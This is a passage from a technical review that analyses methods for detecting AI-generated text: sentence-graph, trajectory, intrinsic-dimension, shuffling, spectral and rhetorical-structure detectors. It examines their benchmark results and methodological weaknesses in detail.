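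The p-values are all far below 0.001, but they show only that a difference exists. The p-values for MULTITuDE and AIGTBench are also too small to match the correlations listed beside them. With 1,000 texts in each group, p-values that small would require an $r$ of about 0.42 for MULTITuDE and 0.47 for AIGTBench. Even with correlations that large, the AUROC would be no higher than 0.73.

The variances are tiny because RoBERTa was not trained to compare sentences, and its raw embeddings tend to have similarities close to 1. If they do here, the 0.6 threshold would link nearly every sentence to every other, which would explain why moving it anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 changed CSFG's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Another table in the same paper lists an average variance of 0.0011 for human texts, hundreds of times higher, so an absolute threshold taken from the paper would be unreliable.

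### What the trained network adds

CSFG is much more accurate than its raw statistic. Park and Kim trained it on 70% of the texts from the four benchmarks, used 15% to choose the best version and tested it on the rest:

| Detector | Accuracy | False positive rate | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSFG | 97.1% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| SeqXGPT | 93.0% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| DeTeCtive | 87.8% | 6.7% | 17.7% |
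| CoCo | 86.0% | 23.0% | 5.0% |
| RoBERTa detector | 82.8% | 5.9% | 28.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 70.5% | 17.3% | 17.3% |

SeqXGPT and DeTeCtive are trained classifiers that use no sentence graph. CSFG's main advantage over both is its lower false positive rate. SeqXGPT misses fewer machine texts than CSFG but wrongly flags about one human text in eight. The Fast-DetectGPT row contains an error, since misclassifying 17.3% of each class would give an accuracy of 82.7%, not the figure listed.

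A threshold on the variance could not have reached close to 97% accuracy, so most of the accuracy must come from something other than the variance. The network receives 778 numbers describing the content and style of each sentence, and removing the deviation feature lowered accuracy by only 0.17 points.

Park and Kim compared CSFG with a ready-made RoBERTa detector, which they ran through an online service. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the same texts as CSFG would have been the obvious comparison, because CSFG uses RoBERTa's embeddings. In CoCo's experiments, ordinary RoBERTa with full training came within a point of the graph model, so the 14-point gap between CSFG and the ready-made detector may be due more to training data than to graphs. The test texts also came from the same collections as the training texts, and CSFG did much worse on text from GPT-5, on news and on short documents.

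### A text as a path

*Latent Trajectory Discrimination for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, 2026) treats a text as a path through embedding space instead of using a graph. Its detector is called GTCL, for Geometric Trajectory and Contrastive Learning.

It takes 32 windows of 64 words, each starting eight words after the previous one. A frozen embedding model turns each window into a vector, which a trainable transformer then adjusts. Subtracting each vector $z_i$ from the next gives 31 steps:

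$$\delta_i=z_{i+1}-z_i.$$

An article about ferries and one about tax lie in different parts of the space. Subtracting each window's position from the next one's removes any offset that all the windows of a text share, so the resulting steps should depend less on the subject than the positions do.

To compare texts $a$ and $b$, GTCL multiplies their steps together and adds up the results:

$$s(a,b)=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,\langle\delta^a_i,\delta^b_j\rangle,\qquad w_{ij}\propto e^{-0.2(i-j)}.$$

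The inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is large when two steps point the same way. Steps at the same position in both texts get the most weight, a step five places earlier in $b$ gets 37% as much, and later steps in $b$ get none. The measure therefore counts two texts as similar if their meaning shifts in similar directions at about the same points.

Training concentrates on difficult cases. For each text $a$, GTCL collects the 64 texts of the other class that most resemble it and the 63 texts of its own class that least resemble it. It then adjusts the transformer to reduce

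$$\mathcal{L}_a=-\frac{1}{|P_a|}\sum_{p\in P_a}\log\frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{n\in G_a\setminus\{a\}}e^{s(a,n)/\tau}},$$

where $P_a$ is the set of texts from the same class, $G_a$ is the whole group and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Take a group with one other text from each class and $\tau=1$. If $a$ has a similarity of 1 to its own class and 2 to the other, the fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Swapping the two similarities raises the fraction to 0.73 and cuts the loss to 0.31.

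GTCL classifies a text using the labels of its nine nearest training texts. According to the paper, it finds these neighbors by comparing the window vectors themselves, which could restore some of the influence of subject matter that the subtraction had reduced.

Bonifazi and colleagues trained one detector on 80% of three datasets combined and tested it on the remaining 20% of each. The Reviews dataset contains peer reviews of scientific papers, some written by people and some by Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. NYT-AI pairs *New York Times* articles with versions written by six models, and the RAID subset contains text written by ChatGPT, Llama and Mistral.

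| Dataset | GTCL accuracy | DeTeCtive | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 98% | 90% | 57% |
| NYT-AI | 98% | 94% | 43% |
| RAID subset | 83% | 81% | 75% |

GTCL came first on all three datasets, though its lead on RAID was small. Replacing the embedding model with one four times as large changed accuracy by at most a point.

The 98% accuracy on NYT-AI should be compared with the 86% that a detector would score by flagging everything, since six in seven of the documents are machine-written. GTCL's $F_1$ was 0.99 for machine text and 0.91 for human text, a macro-F1 of 0.95. Bonifazi and colleagues do not report a false positive rate. If the test set had the same mix of human and machine text as the whole dataset, the rounded scores imply that GTCL flagged between 6% and 17% of the human articles, which is too many for a newspaper editor checking freelance submissions.

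GTCL also covers only the start of a long document. Its 32 windows start eight words apart and end at word 312, while the average document has 975 words in NYT-AI and 2,072 in Reviews. Doubling the number of windows extended coverage to 568 words but did not improve accuracy on any dataset. When the windows started one word apart, GTCL covered only 95 words, and its accuracy on NYT-AI was still 97%, so on that dataset it can't depend on how an article develops from beginning to end. The same change lowered accuracy to 81% on Reviews and 66% on RAID, so GTCL may need a longer stretch of those texts, or at least larger steps between windows.

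GTCL pads documents shorter than 312 words by repeating the last window, which produces steps of length zero. A classifier could learn to recognise short texts from these steps, regardless of how coherent the texts are.

### Is machine text smoother or burstier?

The theories behind CSFG and GTCL conflict. Park and Kim found that similarity between neighbouring sentences varies more in machine text. Bonifazi and colleagues argue that predicting one token at a time makes machine text change more evenly, and their measurements support this. Before any training, the standard deviation of step sizes was 0.054 for human texts and 0.043 for machine texts on Reviews, 0.062 and 0.052 on NYT-AI, and 0.039 and 0.035 on RAID. Assuming normal distributions, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60.

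Evidence from fiction supports the view that machine-written text is smoother. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut 3,023 *New Yorker* stories at several points and had OLMo, an open 32-billion-parameter model, continue them. They measured the distance between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences and divided its standard deviation by its mean, so a lower ratio means more even steps. The ratio was 0.105 for the original endings, 0.096 for the model before it was trained to follow instructions, and 0.081 after that training was complete. The fully trained model's steps were more even but not smaller, as their average distance was slightly larger (1.167 against 1.133).

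*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that human writing also changes more in meaning from year to year than matched machine writing, but it measured changes between texts, not within them.

The choice between distance and similarity does not explain the disagreement. For embeddings of length 1, the distance $d$ and the cosine similarity are related by

$$\mathrm{sim}=1-\frac{d^2}{2}.$$

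Converting Li and colleagues' figures in this way gives a similarity variance of roughly 0.018 for the human endings and 0.012 for the machine ones, so their machine stories would also look smoother on Park and Kim's measure. But these variances are thousands of times larger than those Park and Kim obtained from RoBERTa, and embedding models that differ so much in scale may also give different results for which transitions are unusual.

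GTCL measures changes between overlapping 64-word windows rather than between sentences. Neighbouring windows share 56 words, so each step reflects eight words dropped and eight added. A sudden change between two sentences is therefore spread over several steps and can look gradual.

The generator also matters, and the best evidence comes from Park and Kim's own results. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 were given the same prompt and compared with the same human texts. Gemini's transition variance was more than twice the human level, while GPT-5's was below it. Differences in genre or measurement can't explain this. Park and Kim extend their hypothesis to cover both directions, which makes it compatible with the data but also harder to refute.

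Sudden drops in similarity raise the variance just as bursts of similarity do, so a high variance doesn't show which of them a text contains. Neighbouring similarities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, where the text suddenly repeats itself, have the same variance as 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, where it suddenly changes the subject. Park and Kim attribute high variance in general to repetition, but they attribute Gemini's to abrupt changes of topic. Counting large positive and negative deviations separately would show which explanation is right.

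As with latent perplexity, anyone using this measure therefore needs to check whether machine writing has higher or lower variance than human writing for the relevant kind of text. GPT-5's texts have lower variance on average than human texts, so a fixed rule that treats high variance as a sign of machine writing would rank them, on average, as more human.

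## Scores that need little or no training: embedding geometry, shuffling and fluctuation

CSFG and GTCL were trained on thousands of labelled texts. Other scores need only an off-the-shelf language model, a formula, and a threshold or a few fitted distributions. One measures the geometry of a text's embeddings, another the change in its perplexity after shuffling, and a third the fluctuation of its token probabilities.

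### The dimension of a cloud of tokens

*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023) measured the intrinsic dimension of individual texts. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move within a shape, however many coordinates describe each point. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, still has an intrinsic dimension of two, because there are only two independent directions along its surface. RoBERTa represents each token as 768 numbers that depend on the token and the words around it, so a text of 300 tokens becomes a set of 300 points in a 768-dimensional space. The average intrinsic dimension of these sets was about 9 for human texts and about 7.5 for machine texts.

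The estimate relies on minimum spanning trees. Such a tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the points. On a line, extra points between the two ends do not make the tree any longer. In a square, four times as many points lie about half as far apart, so the tree has four times as many links of half the length and is twice as long overall. In a cube it takes eight times as many points to halve the distances, and the tree becomes four times as long. In general, for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the length of the tree grows as

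$$L(n)\propto n^{1-1/d}.$$

Plotting the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of $n$ gives a straight line with slope $k=1-1/d$, and therefore

$$d=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

To score a text, the program draws random samples of its tokens in different sizes, builds a tree for each sample and fits a line to the results. It repeats this several times and averages the estimates. In an earlier version of the algorithm, the estimate for a text this short could vary by up to 35% with the random seed, and was sometimes negative.

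The estimate is unstable because a small difference in slope produces a large difference in dimension. A dimension of 9 corresponds to a slope of 0.889, and a dimension of 7.5 to a slope of 0.867. Doubling the number of tokens makes the tree 1.85 times as long at dimension 9 and 1.82 times as long at dimension 7.5. An error of 0.01 in the slope would change a human text's estimated dimension from 9 to 8.3 or 9.9.

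Individual texts also vary. In three kinds of human writing, the standard deviation of the dimension was between 1.0 and 1.3. If human and machine scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.2, a gap of 1.5 between the averages gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\Big(\frac{1.5}{1.2\sqrt{2}}\Big)\approx 0.81,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify 27% of each class. The measured results are close to this. On Wikipedia-style text by ChatGPT in ten languages, AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Chinese to 0.83 for Spanish, with 0.78 for English. On introductions to English Wikipedia articles, the threshold that makes both error rates equal gave 26.8% errors of each kind.

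### Stability under shift, and what later work found

The dimension attracted attention in 2023 because its modest accuracy held up when the source of the texts changed. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared it with a trained RoBERTa classifier on text from Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Exchange, with GPT-3.5 as the generator. The classifier was at least 99% accurate on the source it had trained on, but only 39% to 69% accurate on the other two. A threshold on the dimension was 77% to 86% accurate in every combination of training and test source.

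The classifier was still more accurate when only the generator changed. When it was trained on one of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3.5 and tested on another, its accuracy was at least 93%, compared with 76% to 84% for the dimension score. The dimension score is therefore the better choice when the kind of writing is unpredictable, but the classifier is better when only the generator is unknown.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the dimension detected 40% of GPT-3.5's texts, 28% of OPT's and 25% of GPT-2's. After the paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrote the GPT-3.5 texts, the dimension detected 41% of them, while the detection rate of OpenAI's detector fell from 30% to 16%.

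The score also wrongly flagged fewer essays by second-language writers than the commercial detectors of the time did, though it was still far from fair to them. With a threshold set on Wikipedia text, it flagged 26% of English-test essays by non-native speakers and fewer than 1% of essays by native speakers. GPTZero flagged 52% of the non-native essays and OpenAI's detector flagged 58%. After GPT-4 improved the wording of those essays, the score flagged only 8% of them.

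Two years later, several of the same researchers contributed to *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the gap between human and machine text as a property of early GPT models that shrinks for newer ones, citing a 2024 study that some of the team had worked on. It also contradicts the claim that human writing has about the same dimension whatever its genre, reporting averages of 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical texts, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, forum posts and fiction.

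Those figures come from the embeddings of Gemma, a small open model from Google, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2023 averages. But the order of the genres was nearly the same with RoBERTa and a third model. The difference between a scientific paper and a short story can be twice the 1.5 points that originally separated human from machine writing, so a threshold chosen for stories would wrongly flag many papers written by scientists.

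### Mostly a measure of repeated words

Pedashenko and colleagues also looked for properties of a text that correlate with a high dimension. With RoBERTa's embeddings, the dimension correlated at 0.71 with the variety of words in a moving window of text, and at −0.60 with the share of content words that neighbouring sentences have in common. With Gemma's embeddings, the correlations were weaker (0.47 and −0.40). The variety of sentence structures hardly correlated with the dimension.

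Repeated words probably affect the dimension by adding short links to the tree, since two occurrences of the same word tend to have similar embeddings. A larger sample of tokens contains more such pairs, so the tree's total length grows more slowly and the slope is lower.

One of their experiments supports this reading. They scrambled the inner letters of every word, the same way each time it appeared, so "ferry" might become "frery" throughout. This garbles the words but preserves the pattern of repetition. RoBERTa's median dimension barely changed, from 9.11 to 9.14. Gemma's rose from 8.69 to 11.17, so the result depends on the embedding model, but the original detector uses RoBERTa for English.

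The dimension thus contains little information about how a document develops. The tree joins points without regard to their place in the text, and the order of the text affects the tree only through the context RoBERTa uses to embed each token. Overlap between neighbouring sentences is a form of cohesion, but it lowers the dimension and so makes a text look more machine-like. A careful human author who keeps to the same technical terms therefore scores as more machine-like than one who varies them.

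Whether machine text scores higher or lower than human text is no more consistent for this score than for perplexity. Tulchinskii and colleagues acknowledge that text generated at a high temperature has a higher dimension than human text. Pedashenko and colleagues left out texts under 150 tokens because the estimate varies too much at that length. They also found that, after allowing for length, the dimension was almost uncorrelated with how predictable the text was, so it could be useful to someone combining several scores.

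Some papers on the intrinsic dimension of texts measure a different quantity. For example, *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) treats each excerpt as a single point and measures the dimension of the region around it in a collection of 15,000 others. Its findings do not carry over to a detector that measures the dimension of the cloud of points within one text.

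### Perplexity before and after shuffling

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) presents a detector that uses word order directly. La Cava and Tagarelli suppose that language models keep neighbouring sentences consistent but don't plan the whole text, while people move between sentences in more varied ways. If so, shuffling should raise the perplexity of machine text more than that of human text, because it damages smooth transitions more than less regular ones.

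1. The program shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and leaves the paragraphs in their original order. If a paragraph has only one sentence, it shuffles the words of that sentence instead.
2. GPT-Neo computes the perplexity of the original and of the shuffled text.
3. The program combines the two perplexities in up to five ways: their sum, difference, ratio, the logarithm of the ratio, and the percentage change. If perplexity rises from 10 to 13, these are 23, 3, 1.3, 0.26 and 30%.
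4. For each of these features, the program looks up how common the value is among human texts and among machine texts of the same kind. If a ratio of 1.3 has a density of 1.5 in the human distribution and 0.5 in the machine one, the probability of a machine is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 25%, and the feature votes "human". The majority decides.

The method is lightly tuned, although La Cava and Tagarelli call it zero-shot and training-free. The distributions in its last step are fitted to human and GPT-3 texts, separately for news, recipes, poems and other genres. Users therefore need to know the genre of their text and have examples of both human and machine writing.

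The votes are also not fully independent. The ratio, its logarithm and the percentage change can each be calculated from the others, so they always rank texts in the same order. La Cava and Tagarelli found the percentage change redundant in most cases.

They tested the detector on RAID, a benchmark with 11 generators from GPT-2 to GPT-4, eight kinds of text and 11 kinds of alteration to the machine texts. They also tested it on news in 18 languages from the MULTITuDE benchmark, with GPT-3.5 as the generator, and kept the distributions fitted on English news.

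| Test | Luminol-AIDetect | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kinds of text: false positives | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 8 kinds of text: machine texts missed | 3.1% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 11 alterations: machine texts missed | 9.4% | 22.0% | 32.7% |
| 18 languages: false positives | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 18 languages: machine texts missed | 8.7% | 82.3% | 58.0% |

The share of machine-written texts that the detector missed varied widely. It missed no Reddit posts, reviews or Wikipedia articles, but it missed 15% of the abstracts, mostly those by Cohere models. When some letters were replaced with look-alike characters from other alphabets, it missed fewer than 1% of texts, while both rivals missed 98%. When words were replaced with synonyms, it missed 32%, while the rivals missed more than 70%. But it missed 19% of paraphrased texts, slightly more than Fast-DetectGPT (17%) and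 Binoculars (14%). Across languages, the share missed ranged from none in Arabic, Greek and Russian to 51% in Slovene.

The two error rates in each test also seem to come from different versions of the detector. La Cava and Tagarelli tuned the settings once to minimise false positives and again to minimise missed texts, so a user could not count on getting both rates at once. They appear to have chosen the settings using results on the same generators, alterations and languages that the table covers, which would favour their detector over its rivals. The versions with few false positives also ignore features whose values are improbable for either class, and give no verdict if no features remain.

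The scoring model also matters. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 raised the false positive rate across the 18 languages from zero to 6%.

### Line breaks in the test data

La Cava and Tagarelli's statistics on the RAID texts suggest a simpler explanation for much of this success. The human texts average exactly 1.00 paragraphs in all eight kinds of writing, including news articles and recipes, so they have probably lost their line breaks. The machine texts still have theirs, and many of their paragraphs are a single sentence.

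The detector therefore reorders the sentences of a human news article, leaving each one intact, but scrambles the words in a typical machine-written one, which does far more damage. "Mara missed the ferry" is still good English after the wrong sentence, but "ferry the missed Mara" is not. After shuffling, the average perplexity of machine-written news rose from 4.4 to 66, while that of human news rose only from 13.0 to 16.7.

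If line breaks cause the difference, the ratio of the two perplexities should work best where machine paragraphs are shortest. The table below shows the layout of GPT-3's texts and how well the ratio separates them from human texts. The AUROCs are converted from the rank correlations in the paper.

| Kind of text | Paragraphs per machine text | Sentences per paragraph | AUROC of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
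| Abstracts | 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.50 |
| Reviews | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.80 |
| Reddit posts | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| Books | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia | 5.1 | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| Recipes | 12.8 | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| Poetry | 10.3 | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| News | 9.6 | 1.1 | 1.00 |

The pattern is close to what line breaks would produce. Abstracts are the fairest comparison because both human and GPT-3 abstracts are single paragraphs, and there the ratio does no better than guessing. The detector can still recognise most machine-written abstracts because it also uses the sum of the two perplexities, which separates them from human ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The sum is high whenever the original perplexity is high, so on abstracts the detector works largely as an ordinary perplexity score.

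Sentence order may still have some effect, since the ratio reached an AUROC of 0.70 on abstracts when GPT-2 did the scoring. The other figures don't show how large the effect is. Measuring it would require repeating the test with the line breaks removed from the machine texts or restored in the human ones. None of RAID's alterations does this. One inserts extra paragraph breaks, but only into machine texts.

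The danger for users is false positives. Journalists often write one-sentence paragraphs, and a human article with its line breaks intact would have its words scrambled in the same way as the machine texts. The near-zero false positive rate on RAID is little evidence of how often such articles would be misclassified.

Even with clean data, the method would test coherence only within paragraphs. It never changes the order of the paragraphs, so it cannot directly test whether an argument's sections or a story's scenes follow sensibly from one another. It tests sentence order when a paragraph has several sentences, but little more than grammar when a paragraph has only one.

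### The fluctuation of token probabilities

Perplexity averages the probabilities of the tokens in a text. *SpecDetect* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the probabilities swing around that average. People occasionally choose a word that is very unlikely under a language model, which produces a sharp dip in the sequence of log-probabilities. Generators mostly produce likely words, so their sequences are flatter.

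SpecDetect obtains the log-probability of each token from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and subtracts the average. It then applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the sequence as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The score is the total energy of these waves, which is the sum of their squared amplitudes, and a high score suggests a human author. Only the threshold needs training.

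The score ignores how surprises are spaced over a document, although its description suggests a measure of rhythm. Luo and colleagues tried several features that describe the speed of the waves, but human and machine texts overlapped heavily on them. Only the size of the fluctuations separated the two.

In their 2026 analysis of the method, Luo and colleagues derive what the energy amounts to. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, the average energy over all $N$ waves is

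$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}|X_k|^2=N\sigma^2,$$

where $X_k$ is the size of wave $k$, $N$ the number of tokens and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the log-probabilities. Take a text of four tokens with log-probabilities of −1, −3, −1 and −3, and another with −1, −1, −3 and −3. The first alternates and the second drops once, but both have a variance of 1 and an average energy of 4. A program could leave out the Fourier transform and compute the variance directly. The order of the words still matters in the limited sense in which it matters for perplexity, since each token's probability depends on what came before. Otherwise SpecDetect contains no information about document structure, and it belongs with the token-level detectors.

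The formula also shows that the score depends on length. Luo and colleagues use the average energy in 2026 to remove the influence of length, but the average is still proportional to $N$. The 2025 version adds up the energies without averaging, so its score grows roughly with the square of the length. Suppose a machine text has 1,000 tokens and a variance of 4, and a human text has 300 tokens and a variance of 8. Their average energies are 4,000 and 2,400, so the machine text looks more human only because it is longer. The standard tests could not reveal this because each machine text had the same length as its human counterpart. Dividing the average energy by $N$ would leave only the variance and solve the problem.

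### Why human text fluctuates more, and when it does not

Luo and colleagues explain the variance by dividing tokens into a head, the likely choices at each point, and a tail, the unlikely ones. If a share $\gamma$ of the tokens comes from the tail, then

$$\sigma^2=(1-\gamma)\,\sigma^2_{\text{head}}+\gamma\,\sigma^2_{\text{tail}}+\gamma(1-\gamma)(\mu_{\text{tail}}-\mu_{\text{head}})^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average log-probability in each group. As an illustration, let head tokens have an average of −1 and a variance of 1, and tail tokens an average of −7 and a variance of 4. An author who takes 10% of words from the tail has a variance of 4.5, and a generator that takes 5% has one of 2.9. Most of the difference comes from the last term, the jumps between likely and unlikely words.

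Using more unlikely words also raises perplexity, so the two scores overlap. In a comparison of several token-level scores on stories, one common factor accounted for 84% of the variation. The factor that distinguished SpecDetect from average probability accounted for 9%.

This smaller factor still helps. Luo and colleagues tested SpecDetect on continuations by 12 generators, from GPT-2 to Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and got an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.76 for average log-probability and 0.88 for Fast-DetectGPT. SpecDetect did better on stories (0.93) and answers to questions (0.92) than on news (0.81), and it reached only 0.71 on news by GPT-4 Turbo. A variant, SpecDetect++, compares a text's score with those of 100 alternatives sampled from GPT-J, which raises the average to 0.93. If the alternatives are as long as the text, this comparison should also cancel the effect of length.

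Automatic paraphrasing lowered SpecDetect's average AUROC only slightly for three of the generators, from 0.87 to 0.85. Short texts are harder to classify because they may contain too few unlikely words for a stable estimate of the variance. For news generated by the 13-billion-parameter Llama, AUROC fell from 0.70 on the full texts to 0.59 on texts cut to 60 words.

A high sampling temperature can reverse the usual difference between human and machine scores, as it does with perplexity and intrinsic dimension. In the 2026 tests, machine text could fluctuate more than human text at temperatures above 1.2.

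Luo and colleagues also tested SpecDetect on texts that people and machines had written together. They measured how often an edit moved the score in the expected direction; guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4 polished individual words in a human text, the score moved towards "machine" in only 53% of cases, because most of the author's unlikely words were still there. When a model wrote the last two-thirds of a text that a person had begun, the figure was 81% for GPT-4 and 97% for Llama 2. When GPT-4 rewrote a text completely, it was 47%.

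Disguising machine text was easier. Luo and colleagues used machine texts to which GPT-4 had added typos and other mistakes to imitate a human writer. The score moved towards "human" in 88% of cases, although the edits had made the writing worse.

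## Comparing the rhetorical structure of texts

A similarity score shows that two sentences are related, but not how. The second might explain the first, contradict it or add a detail. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which the linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1988, names each connection and arranges all the connections in a text as a tree. Several detectors look for differences between the trees of human and machine texts.

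### From a paragraph to a tree

An RST parser is a program that builds the tree. It cuts the text into elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses, and joins neighbouring units into larger parts until one part covers the whole text. A parser might analyse a short invented paragraph like this:

```
Elaboration (1-4)
├── Cause (1-2)
│   ├── 1  The ferry stopped running in March
│   └── 2  because its engine had failed.
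└── Contrast (3-4)
    ├── 3  The operator has ordered a new engine,
    └── 4  but it will not arrive before summer.
```

Each join has a label, its discourse relation. In most relations one part, the nucleus, carries the main point and the other, the satellite, supports it. Unit 1 is the nucleus of the Cause relation, because the paragraph would still make sense without unit 2. The two halves of the Contrast matter equally, so both are nuclei. At the top, the second sentence is a satellite of the first. Someone else might label the top relation Temporal, and such disagreements are common in RST.

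### Discourse motifs

The simplest features are the shares of each relation, which in the example are one-third each for Elaboration, Cause and Contrast. These shares ignore how the relations fit together, so *Threads of Subtlety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counts small recurring pieces of the tree, which it calls discourse motifs. An earlier survey of machine-made data from the same laboratory, *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024), reported that machine texts lack the structural complexity of human ones.

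Kim and colleagues turn each relation into a triangle, with one node for the relation and one for each of its two parts. Triangles that share a node form larger motifs, such as a Cause inside an Elaboration. There are 69 distinct motifs with one triangle, 592 with two and 2,394 with three. To find the informative ones, they multiply a motif's frequency in a text by

$$\log\frac{1+N}{1+N_m},$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $N_m$ the number that contain the motif. In a collection of 1,000 texts, this factor is 0.001 for a motif that occurs in 999 of them and 2.3 for one that occurs in 99. The selection left 207 motifs.

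A text has two features for each motif. The first is the motif's share of all the motifs in the text, and the second is that share multiplied by the motif's average distance from the top of the tree. In the ferry paragraph, the Elaboration triangle consists of the top node and two nodes one link below it, so its average distance is 0.67, while the Cause triangle's is 1.67. The second feature therefore rises when a motif lies deeper in the tree, but also when it is simply more common.

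Kim and colleagues tested the features on HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, and on DeepfakeTextDetect, which covers ten kinds of writing and 27 generators. They added the motifs to two other classifiers: a graph network that takes the tree and an embedding of each unit as input, and Longformer, a language model for long texts. The table shows F1 scores.

| Classifier | HC3 | DeepfakeTextDetect | Unseen domains and generators |
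|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs only | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Graph network | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Graph network with motifs | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Longformer | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Longformer with motifs | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The motifs alone do little better than guessing, which would score about 0.5 on balanced data. Adding them to Longformer raises its score by one to three points on familiar kinds of text and by eight on unfamiliar ones. The eight-point gain is the most useful result in the paper and also the most puzzling, since the motifs were no help on those texts by themselves. They may help only in combination with the wording. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gain, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

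Most texts in these collections have only a few hundred tokens, so Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 fill gaps in 20 Project Gutenberg stories of up to about ten pages. When the gaps were five paragraphs long, adding the motifs raised Longformer's F1 from 0.45 to 0.71. Scores were low because Longformer, with or without the motifs, labelled many human texts as machine-written. Kim and colleagues had to leave out the stories that GPT-4 had continued freely from the first paragraph, which were the closest match to a fully machine-written long document, because they were too long for the parser.

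The relations that distinguish machine text vary by collection. In the Gutenberg stories, Temporal relations became more common in the machine versions as the gaps grew. In the DeepfakeTextDetect stories, they were more common in human writing. A classifier can learn either pattern from examples, but these results don't support a fixed rule.

### Relations between neighbouring sentences

In *Discourse Features Enhance Detection of Document-Level Machine-Generated Content*, Li, Milling and colleagues (2024) presented DTransformer, a detector that uses the relations of the Penn Discourse Treebank instead of a tree. The treebank is a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled how one stretch of text relates to another. In DTransformer, an encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a second model predicts the relation between each sentence and the one before it, and a decoder combines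 the sequences of vectors and relations to decide whether the text is machine-written.

DTransformer reached 99% accuracy on stories that GPT-3.5 had summarised and then expanded again. A similar model without the discourse relation labels reached 53%, and Li, Milling and colleagues credit the labels with the difference. But the commercial detector GPTZero classified 95% of the same stories correctly, so they contained plenty of evidence for a classifier to use, which suggests that the comparison model had failed to learn. Their RoBERTa baseline had the same problem, labelling nearly everything human and scoring about 50% on every main dataset. The paper therefore provides no credible measure of how much discourse information adds to a working text classifier.

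Length may explain some of the 99%, because DTransformer receives one relation label per sentence, and the machine stories averaged 28 sentences while the human ones averaged 42.

DTransformer scored 70% on answers to questions, while the methods it was compared with scored between 50% and 52%. The machine versions were human answers rewritten by the paraphrasing program DIPPER, with its reordering setting at the maximum. The result is therefore decent evidence that relation labels help to detect scrambled text, but much weaker evidence about how a language model orders its own ideas.

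### A network that follows the tree

*Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole tree. Its detector, RACE, represents each unit by the average of its RoBERTa token embeddings, and each relation by the average of the units below it. A graph network then passes information along the links of the tree, using a different transformation for each of 18 types of relation. A classifier takes the top node's final vector and assigns the text to one of four classes: purely human texts, purely machine texts, human drafts that a model polished, and machine drafts that someone disguised.

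The 16,000 texts come from HART, a benchmark of essays, news, creative writing and arXiv papers. In the main test, some versions of the same original text could be in the training data and others in the test data. A stricter test kept all versions of a text in the same set. The detection rates below are averages over the four classes, with each threshold set so that 1% of the texts outside a class are wrongly assigned to it.

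| Detector | Detection rate, main test | Detection rate, stricter test | AUROC, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 83.1% | 81.9% | 0.966 |
| RoBERTa | 75.4% | 78.6% | 0.984 |
| CoCo | 79.7% | 71.5% | 0.975 |
| Longformer with motifs | 77.2% | 62.8% | 0.971 |

In the stricter test, RACE's lead over plain RoBERTa shrinks from eight points to three, and RoBERTa has the higher AUROC. The remaining lead comes mostly from the polished drafts. On purely machine-written text RACE is five points ahead, and on purely human text both score about 99%. The other two discourse-based detectors do worse than RoBERTa in the stricter test, so adding structure does not reliably improve a text classifier.

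Removing the relation labels from RACE, while keeping the links, lowered its detection rate in the main test from 83.1% to 79.0%. This is the most direct estimate of what the labels contribute, but the results without labels had a standard deviation of three points across training runs. Li, Sheng and colleagues did not test the tree without the RoBERTa embeddings, so the motifs' poor result is still the best available evidence on detectors that use structure alone.

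### Are human texts deeper?

According to *Beyond the Final Actor*, people build deeper rhetorical hierarchies than language models do. Its evidence is a count of relations in the HART texts, where Attribution and Temporal were unusually frequent in human writing, and Elaboration and Cause in machine writing. Attribution links a statement to its source, as in "The mayor said / the bridge was safe". It often joins two clauses of one sentence, near the bottom of the tree, so a high count shows that people cite sources more often but not that their trees are deeper. The paper doesn't report the depth of any tree.

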